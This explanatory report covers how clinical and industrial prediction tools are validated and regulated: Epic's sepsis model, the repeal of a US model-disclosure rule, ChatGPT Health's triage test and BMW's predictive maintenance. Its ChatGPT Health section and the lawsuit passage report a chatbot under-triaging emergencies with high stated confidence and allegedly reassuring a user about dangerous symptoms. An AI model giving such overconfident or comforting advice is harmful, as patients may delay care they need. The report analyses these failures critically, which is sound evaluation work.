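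Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
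| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve (AUC), which here is the same as the c-statistic used to judge TriageGO, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own documentation reported 0.76 to 0.83.

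The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. A warning is most useful when nobody has yet suspected sepsis, and the model gave such a warning for about 7% of all sepsis patients.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign largely for payment, often after the patient has left. A code may confirm that a patient had sepsis, but it does not show the hour it began, which is needed to judge whether an alert came early enough. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria with a time of onset. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be meaningful for patients.

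Another problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so the score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Kamran and colleagues later found that when they counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan findings. The company called the test hypothetical because hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, and said that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also cannot improve the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Epic's point about tuning is stronger if tuning means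 refitting the model to each hospital's own patients, which the first version did not allow.

Outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The highest came from a study that, like Epic, identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and the lowest from Kamran's test before treatment. In a study of several hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where patients more often had sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools, including those that predict readmission and missed appointments, generally scored lower in outside tests than in Epic's own figures.

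### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the fixed formula with an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, including Michigan. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score in time.

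| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

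The old version ran in the background on the same patients and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, so the improvement is real. The second row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients that a threshold of 14 caught.

The last row qualifies the 60%. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before having a blood count. These patients made up almost a third of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients. False alarms are also common, for the same base-rate reasons as in fraud detection. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

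All four systems had put the model into use before the test, which could have inflated its measured accuracy, because an alert may prompt a doctor to take cultures and give antibiotics, and the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had done both. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They ran the revised model on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all patients, and 11% of its flags were correct.

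Those figures include many easy cases, because about two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75, and the best-balanced threshold flagged more than a third of them. But the revised model still performed well when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, which is where the first version had failed.

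The definition of sepsis in the four-system test is itself a proxy. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having it, so if the model also missed that patient, the test records a correct result. Wong and colleagues checked the revised model for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found none beyond those expected from the groups' different rates of sepsis. This is only partly reassuring, because a check that relies on doctors' treatment decisions cannot detect whether they overlook sepsis more often in one group, much as predicted cost could not reveal untreated illness.

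It is also unclear whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model helps patients. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But the study only compared the periods before and after the change, and it identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff began to notice and record milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no additional patient survived.

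According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025 despite its poor evaluations, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model. Michigan used the old version for alerts until November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their findings. Hospitals may have had reasons to wait, since switching means training the new version on local data and testing it.

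### Who could look and who had to

Hospitals that used either score could test it against their patients' later records, and the makers had data from many hospitals. No federal rule specifically required any of them to run such a test and publish the result. Both studies depended on access to a hospital's data. Obermeyer's team needed a hospital's cooperation to study the cost-based score, and the Michigan researchers worked for an institution that used Epic's software.

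After the 2019 study, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth asking it either to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. No fine or other penalty against the makers or the hospitals is publicly known in either case. The consequences were mainly bad publicity and, eventually, revised products.

A 2024 rule made federal nondiscrimination law more specific. It prohibits health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support care decisions, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex or age. Checking for race among the inputs would not have identified the cost-based score, which did not use race as an input.

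### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The government also tried requiring disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Developers can choose whether to certify their software, but hospitals need certified software to take part fully in Medicare's programmes. In 2024, 99% of hospitals had it, according to survey data cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

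From January 2025, developers that supplied predictive tools with certified software had to give users 31 facts about each tool, known as source attributes or a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these facts include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks and training data, and how the developer tested it and would monitor it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks. The definition of a predictive tool in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) covers models that learn relationships from training or example data. The fixed clinical rules that many hospitals also use had separate, lighter requirements.

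The rule could have helped a hospital notice that a sepsis model was trained on billing codes, or that a score meant to measure need predicted cost instead, but it did not require tools to be accurate. It applied only to tools supplied with certified record software, so it might not have covered a care management score that a hospital bought separately.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model cards, and its final rule, HTI-5, ends both the disclosure and the risk management duties on 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC cut 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to cut 34. ONC therefore dropped much of its original plan but still removed the model cards. It argued that few clinicians looked at them, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms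 was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse with a few minutes to assess a patient will not read 31 facts about a model. Most commenters on the subject still opposed the change, some because the real readers are the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. FDA device review is only a partial substitute, since it does not cover many tools built into health records.

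Hospitals can still ask for the same information, but they will have to negotiate for it in their contracts. A large hospital group may get it, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. Without a common format, tools will also be harder to compare. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), though it is not clear that new disclosure duties will follow.

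Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI from six companies to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, Medicare's checks led it to send compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

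### How many hospitals test their tools

With the disclosure rule gone, more depends on hospitals' own testing. A team led by Paige Nong at the University of Minnesota analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% used AI or predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias on that data, or about 40% and 29% of all the hospitals. Of the hospitals that used models, 79% had models from the company that supplied their health records system.

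Use has grown since. ASTP (2025), a survey brief from ONC (then called ASTP), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital counted as evaluating its models can therefore still be using some that nobody there has checked. Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluation, which may bring in more expertise or lead each group to assume that another has done the work.

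Wealthier hospitals, members of larger health systems and hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test locally, and Healthcare Dive quotes the researchers' warning of a "growing digital divide". Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few cases. If it saw 5,000 patients a year and sepsis were as common as at MetroHealth, where the rate was 2.2%, it would have about 110 cases a year. If a model caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. For a minority group with 20 of those cases, it would be about 21 points, too wide to tell a fair model from a seriously biased one.

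## Triage advice given straight to the public: the ChatGPT Health test

TriageGO and the sepsis scores give their results to a nurse or doctor, who can look at the patient and disagree. When a chatbot gives triage advice to the public, no clinician is there to take a pulse or notice that the patient looks grey. The patient describes the problem, reads the answer and decides whether to go to hospital. The patient can override the software, but usually has no medical training and may be frightened, in pain or hoping to hear that it is nothing.

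OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. It runs on a large language model, a form of machine learning that generates text, so the urgency level is part of the written answer and outsiders have no visible risk score or threshold to check. At first only a small group of early users had access, and nobody in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. In July OpenAI rolled out a dedicated space called Health in ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week.

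### How the test worked

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They ran the test on 9–11 January, starting two days after the launch, when the product used a model called gpt-5-mini thinking.

The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai, wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They entered each of the 60 resulting cases 16 times, once for each combination of four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message included a misleading remark such as a friend's reassurance, and whether it mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance. This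 produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

Three physicians on the research team independently set the correct urgency for each vignette, using published guidelines. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). For half of the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, and the headline figures come from these:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
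|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Press reports have sometimes presented the chatbot's success rates as failure rates. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* gives failure rates of 35% and 48%, which are the shares of non-urgent and emergency cases that the chatbot got right. The mistake is understandable because the paper's abstract puts those numbers straight after the word "failures".

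### Two patients behind the 52%

The emergency figure comes from four vignettes that describe only two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the DKA patient in 5 of 32. In each of these errors, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

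In some asthma responses, the chatbot identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had difficulty with cases that had an "element of time".

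That reading is plausible, but it rests on only two conditions, and the chatbot handled one of them correctly most of the time. Adding the textbook emergencies to the original four vignettes would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often real users with emergencies get bad advice, because the researchers chose the cases rather than drawing them from real conversations.

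The over-triage rate for non-urgent cases was 65% overall, but 34% when the message included test results and 95% when it did not. Most of the errors were one level too high, and none of these patients was told to go to the emergency department. The four non-urgent conditions included rectal bleeding in a young adult and blood in the urine after exercise, and the correct answer stayed "monitor at home" even when the reassuring findings were missing. Suggesting an appointment to someone who reports bleeding and has not been examined is defensible. But most people asking at home will have no test results, so a product used on this scale could send many of them to doctors unnecessarily.

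Misleading remarks had a measurable effect only in the vignettes with two acceptable triage levels. In those vignettes, they raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of the changed advice was still acceptable. The test showed no significant effect of race or sex, but there were too few errors to rule one out. The data are compatible with an under-triage rate up to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients.

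### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US suicide and crisis line. The researchers tested when it appeared using seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Each scenario again had two versions, making 14 vignettes, and each vignette had 16 variants, for 224 responses. The counts in the study's supplement add up to 41 banners, or 18% of responses. Ten of the 14 vignettes never produced one.

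The most striking case involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on suicide risk. The written advice in both versions was still to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had rated as acceptable.

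Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and call the pattern inverted, with more banners for patients who had no specific method in mind, but the evidence for this is weaker. By the supplement's classification, banners appeared in 17% of responses for active suicidal thoughts with a method, 24% for active thoughts without one, and 6% for passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. All the banners in the 24% group came from a single scenario, which the supplement classes as active although the scenario's title calls the thoughts passive. The data show that the banner was unreliable, which is a serious problem, but not that it was more likely to appear for patients at lower risk.

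Users also can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot a bad answer. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 vignettes and found 23 emergencies that chatbots under-triaged. Stated confidence was high in all 23, and in 95.6% of all ratings.

### Fixed answers and free conversation

OpenAI welcomed outside research but objected to the test's method. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the product is built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, not for giving a single recommendation from one message. The company also said it was still improving safety before a wider release.

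The test ruled out conversation. Its standard message told the chatbot to use only the information given, to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first, and to state its confidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes the hedged advice an open conversation might produce, but they consider the test lenient because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

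Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much the test format affected the results. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer, and used two language models to sort the free-text answers into the four triage levels.

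| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text made the emergency results look worse, whereas OpenAI's objection would suggest the opposite. But every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell into level C, "within 24–48 hours". When the researchers read the answers on the two symptoms-only emergencies, they found advice to be seen the same day, often with instructions on when to go to the emergency department. The scale has no level for "today", so a judge has to choose between "now" and level C. Part of the 50% therefore comes from the scale, but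 the researchers cannot say how much, because each format produced a new answer and the advice itself may have changed.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation corrected the models' triage errors. That claim relied on new cases written with the help of language models. In one case, an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The researchers dropped the general claim after testing the original vignettes.

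The 16.7% in the first row also does not show that newer models have solved the problem. The re-test used only the plainest variant of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health had made just one error on those four variants. Its score across all 60 plain variants was 80.0%, close to the newer models' 81.8%. A smaller check used all 16 variants of each of the two symptoms-only emergencies, asthma and DKA. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 responses for asthma and 9 for DKA.

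Doctors also disagree about the asthma case, which accounted for 28 of the original 33 errors. Three physicians classed it as an emergency and cited guidelines in support, but the one physician who audited the re-test did not think it was necessarily an emergency. The 52% figure therefore depends heavily on a contested case.

Neither team let the patient reply. About 60% of the free-text answers in the re-test made the advice conditional on something the patient had to check, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment. Such a test would show whether the models use the answers well, but not whether a sick person alone at home takes the reading, understands it and comes back. A triage nurse can check on a patient in the waiting room, but a patient following a chatbot's conditional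 plan has to notice when things are getting worse. Sumant Ranji, a patient safety specialist in San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that performance in real triage matters most, and that human clinicians still do better there.

Later models still make such errors in questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. These rates are lower than 52%, but the cases are different, so the gap does not measure progress since January. None of these re-tests used ChatGPT Health.

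### Who answers for the advice

OpenAI is in effect both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT Health. No hospital shares responsibility for the advice, adjusts the system to local conditions or compares the advice with what happened to the patient. If a user stays at home and dies, OpenAI may never find out, and the emergency department will have no record of the case.

Under OpenAI's terms, any use of the output is at the user's "sole risk", and the output is no substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also said in its launch announcement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Yet in the same launch material, as quoted by Ramaswamy and colleagues, OpenAI described a tool designed to recommend how urgently to encourage follow-up with a clinician, which is close to a definition of triage. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told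 CBS News that disclaimers can protect a company but "at some point they give out" when the chatbot's own output contradicts them.

The disclaimer also matters for medical device law, because whether the product is a device depends largely on its intended use, and a company has considerable control over how it describes that use. The US exemption for decision-support software covers advice to health professionals, not to patients, so OpenAI cannot rely on it here. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

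A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 may test these questions. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that in 2025 ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, treated his dizziness and unstable blood pressure as minor and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. He then had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung arteries by blood clots. The complaint says one of his doctors blamed the embolism on his immobility, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT should never replace medical care and that it is misguided to blame chatbots alone for such outcomes.

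Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* lists negligence and strict product liability among the claims. Winters also wants the court to suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors certify them as safe. These are allegations, and they concern an older model. But they describe the kind of use that OpenAI said the Mount Sinai test left out, with the user supplying test results, scans and personal history over a long series of conversations. If they are accurate, more context did not prevent the error. Winters also argues in the complaint that the chatbot's memory of his faith made its reassurance more persuasive.

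### Online requests to English general practices

In England, general practices must offer patients a way to send requests online, and staff then decide how urgent each one is. A clinician is available in principle, but the request has to reach one in time. In a case that did not involve AI, Allan Hamilton emailed his practice about breathing difficulties on 14 November 2023 and got no reply until 17 November, when the practice asked whether he still needed an appointment. By 19 November he had died of pneumonia. The coroner concluded that he would probably not have died when he did if a doctor had seen him on the 14th (Mutch, 2024, *Allan Hamilton*). The practice had no system for tracking emails and no clear process for triaging them.

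The coroner could establish what Hamilton had sent, when he sent it and who should have acted. She addressed her report to SSP Health, which owned the practice, and to the health department. Both had a legal duty to respond within 56 days.

Other failures are harder to trace. In July 2024 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, published *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, a report that examined online request forms. It describes a patient with a history of skin cancer who sent a second request because a skin problem was getting worse. The second form did not mention the earlier cancer, and administrative staff marked it as routine because they assumed the patient was already under follow-up. The patient later needed complex surgery. HSSIB found few official reports of harm from such tools, but staff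 said they did not always report incidents. Several of the tools already included AI that gave triage advice, and staff varied in how well they understood what it did and how accurate it was.

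## Factory maintenance: predictive maintenance in BMW's plants

BMW, the German carmaker, uses predictive maintenance on much of its production equipment. The company has described two uses in some detail: on the welding guns in its body shops and on the conveyors in its assembly halls. It developed the conveyor system itself, so it is both the provider and the deployer, and it also employs the people who work beside the machines. The performance figures for these systems come from BMW.

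### What BMW monitors

A welding gun clamps sheets of metal together and passes a current through them. Each gun makes about 15,000 spot welds a day, according to *Predictive maintenance*, a BMW press release by Holzmueller. BMW collects data from guns around the world, and algorithms analyse it and display the results on a dashboard for maintenance staff. At the Munich plant, robots carry more than 600 of these guns. Many of the robots are hard to reach, so an unexpected replacement can take hours. Seidel's *From press shop to validation* reports that an employee used to check the guns by eye. BMW has since been fitting sensors that measure friction three times per shift. Software flags abnormal readings so that staff can try to schedule the replacement for a production break.

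BMW does not specify whether the welding software uses fixed rules or machine learning. In its engine and motor factories, it uses simple statistical models, and AI for more complex cases.

BMW's plant in Regensburg, Bavaria, uses machine learning to monitor its assembly conveyors. A car comes off the line every 57 seconds, and a fault in one carrier can stop assembly. *Smart maintenance using artificial intelligence* (Graser, 2023) explains that the software uses data the conveyors already produce, so BMW did not have to add sensors. It flags fluctuations in power consumption, abnormal movements and barcodes that are hard to read. It sends each warning to a maintenance control centre, which assigns it to the technician on duty. Technicians can take the carrier off the line and repair it while production continues.

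By late 2023 the system covered about 80% of Regensburg's main assembly lines, and BMW said it prevented at least 500 minutes of stoppages a year. At one car every 57 seconds, 500 minutes is about 526 cars, or roughly half a day's output. BMW does not explain how it estimated the avoided stoppages, or give the number of false alarms or missed faults, although the project manager, Oliver Mrasek, acknowledges that the system cannot catch every fault.

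### From unusual readings to a forecast

*Method for Operating a Conveyor System, and Conveyor System* (2026), a US patent application, describes how software can find a fault on a conveyor that carries car bodies. Each time a fixed conveyor element moves a tray, its controller records the time, the identities of the element and tray, and the average, maximum and variance of the motor's current. A central computer arranges the hourly averages in a table, with a row for each tray and a column for each element. Extra current across a tray's whole row suggests that the tray is defective, while extra current down an element's whole column suggests that the element has a worn motor or bearing. A trained model converts the table into an anomaly score, usually between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold triggers an instruction to service the part.

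An anomaly score shows how unusual a machine's readings are. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the part has an 80% chance of breaking, and it does not predict when the part will break. Regensburg had reached roughly this stage in 2023, when BMW said it still aimed to estimate the time between a detected fault and a stoppage.

A full forecast estimates remaining useful life, the time until a part fails. Koutas and Straub explain in *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) that engineers usually express it as a probability distribution, because sensors are noisy and nobody knows how heavily the machine will be used. Engineers can use that distribution to calculate the chance of failure within the next day, week or month.

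Some models predict only whether a fault will occur within a set period, not how much life a machine has left. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026), in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, tested one on field data from 72 similar production machines in nine factories belonging to one company. Sensors covered motors, bearings, hydraulics, temperatures and tooling. The model used 30 days of readings to predict whether a confirmed fault would follow in the next 7, 14 or 30 days. The researchers trained it on 43 machines, tuned it on 14 and tested it on the other 15. For the 30-day forecast, it caught 80% of the faults, and 82% of its warnings were right.

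Those are good results for a forecast a month ahead, but they depend on how common faults are. The model's overall accuracy was only 82%. If faults had been rare, a model with those detection and warning figures would have classified nearly every period correctly, so faults must have been common in the test, occurring in roughly four or five of every ten periods. In a factory where only 5% of periods contained a fault, the same detection and false alarm rates would make about one warning in four or five correct. The test machines were in the same nine factories as the training machines, and Poland and colleagues do not claim that the model would work at a new site.

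### Weighing a planned stop against a breakdown

The second step turns the forecast into a decision. According to Koutas and Straub, practitioners prefer simple rules to methods such as reinforcement learning, which need more data and are harder to inspect. The usual rule is to service a part when

probability of failure before the next chance to service it > planned cost / failure cost.

According to *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023), a plant should stop a machine once the expected cost of waiting, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the failure cost, exceeds the cost of a planned stop. If a planned stop costs €2,000 and a breakdown costs €40,000, the threshold is 2,000 / 40,000, or a 5% risk of failure. Waiting costs €800 on average at a 2% risk, so the machine keeps running, but €2,400 at a 6% risk,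 so the plant stops it.

The formula gives 5% whether the next chance to service the machine is tomorrow or in a month, although a 5% risk every day is far more dangerous than a 5% risk every month. Even at a weekly interval, a part whose risk stays just below 5% a week has about a 40% chance of failing within ten weeks.

The rule can also leave worn parts in service for too long, because it treats the €2,000 as money saved when waiting usually only postpones the expense. For a part that normally lasts 100 weeks and now has a 4% chance of failing this week, the rule compares an expected loss of €1,600 with the €2,000 and leaves the part in place. But delaying the replacement by a week saves only about €20 (a hundredth of €2,000), while the risk of a breakdown adds an expected €1,520 (4% of the €38,000 difference between a breakdown and a planned stop). Waiting is sensible only if next week's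 readings may well show that the alarm was false.

The 2023 paper acknowledges that the rule is a simplification, since it ignores everything after the next time step. Koutas and Straub's alternative also counts the long-term cost of running and replacing parts. They aim to minimise the average cost per unit of time, which is the expected cost over one part's life divided by the expected length of that life. In tests on simulated data, their rules performed about as well as rules optimised on failure records, which is useful for factories that have few such records.

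On a production line, one stopped machine can also halt the rest. *Branching out* (2026) uses the simple threshold as a benchmark and notes that it applies to each component separately, without regard to the system. Suppose €1,500 of the €2,000 is the cost of stopping the line. Servicing a second part during the same stop then costs only €500, so its threshold falls from 5% to 1.25%. Ingenia's *Adding value through maintenance* calls this opportunistic maintenance. BMW's plan to replace welding tongs during production breaks follows similar reasoning, though its press releases give no costs or thresholds.

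### Putting a price on an injury

The €40,000 in the example covers repairs and lost production. If the same breakdown could injure someone, the plant has to include that too. Setting the failure cost at €400,000 lowers the threshold to 0.5%, which reverses the decision for a machine with a 2% risk:

| Failure cost | Threshold | Expected cost of waiting at 2% risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 5% | €800 | Keep running |
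| €400,000 | 0.5% | €8,000 | Service now |

The machine and the forecast are the same in both rows, so whoever enters the failure cost decides how much risk the workers bear, even if that person is a production planner who sees it as an accounting figure. The €400,000 could come from assuming that one breakdown in ten injures somebody and valuing an injury at €3.6 million, which adds €360,000 to the original cost. People can reasonably disagree about both assumptions, but leaving injuries out of the calculation values them at zero.

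Commercial pressure can also raise the threshold for alerts. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes software that predicts failures of graphics processors in data centres. False alarms lead to expensive work, such as moving computing jobs and inspecting hardware by hand, so the operators tuned the system to raise alerts only when it was likely to be right. Engineers confirmed 40 of its 50 alerts. The total number of failures is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many the system missed. A missed failure in a data centre mostly wastes computing time, but the same policy for a press or a hoist would put people near the machine at greater risk.

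A very low threshold leads to unnecessary repairs, which can also cause injuries because servicing exposes technicians to moving parts, stored pressure and electricity. The forecast may also be too imprecise for such a threshold. If a plant made 1,000 forecasts of a 0.5% risk and saw five failures, the true risk could still be between about 0.2% and 1.2%. Establishing which side of the threshold a machine was on would take many more failures, and a plant should not wait for them to happen. Where a failure could kill someone, a physical guard or an inspection at fixed intervals is more dependable than a finely adjusted risk threshold.

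### Too few breakdowns to learn from

Factories try to prevent machine failures, which leaves the models few examples to learn from. Poland and colleagues point out that records of machines running until they break are largely unavailable in a working fleet, because staff repair the machines first. Early repairs also make it harder to judge whether a warning was right. If a technician replaces a worn bearing, nobody will learn whether it would have lasted another month.

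Researchers often train models on data from laboratory rigs, where they can damage a part deliberately and know what is wrong with it. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write that these models are still difficult to transfer to factories, where noise and operating conditions vary. They used analysts' notes and maintenance work orders in place of reliable fault labels. This is practical, but work orders record what somebody decided to repair, which is not always what was about to fail. They are a proxy for faults, as health spending was for medical need in the care management score.

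### New products and faulty sensors

A model learns what is normal under the conditions in its training data. When a factory starts making something new, healthy machines may produce unfamiliar readings that the model flags as faults. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), a paper on a monitoring system used in electricity generation, found that unfamiliar conditions triggered most of the system's false positives.

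The opposite error, in which the software learns to treat a real failure as normal, is more dangerous. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, studied a steel mill that rolls products of different thickness and strength. Each change of product alters the sensor data, sometimes in ways that look like a failing part. Software that updates itself to fit every change may also adapt to a real failure. The researchers propose detecting the change, updating the model, and showing an engineer which sensors now influence its predictions. In their example of a worn bearing, the influence of one motor current shifted noticeably when the failure began. The data came from a simulator based on measurements at a real mill, so the study shows how the error can happen but not how often it does.

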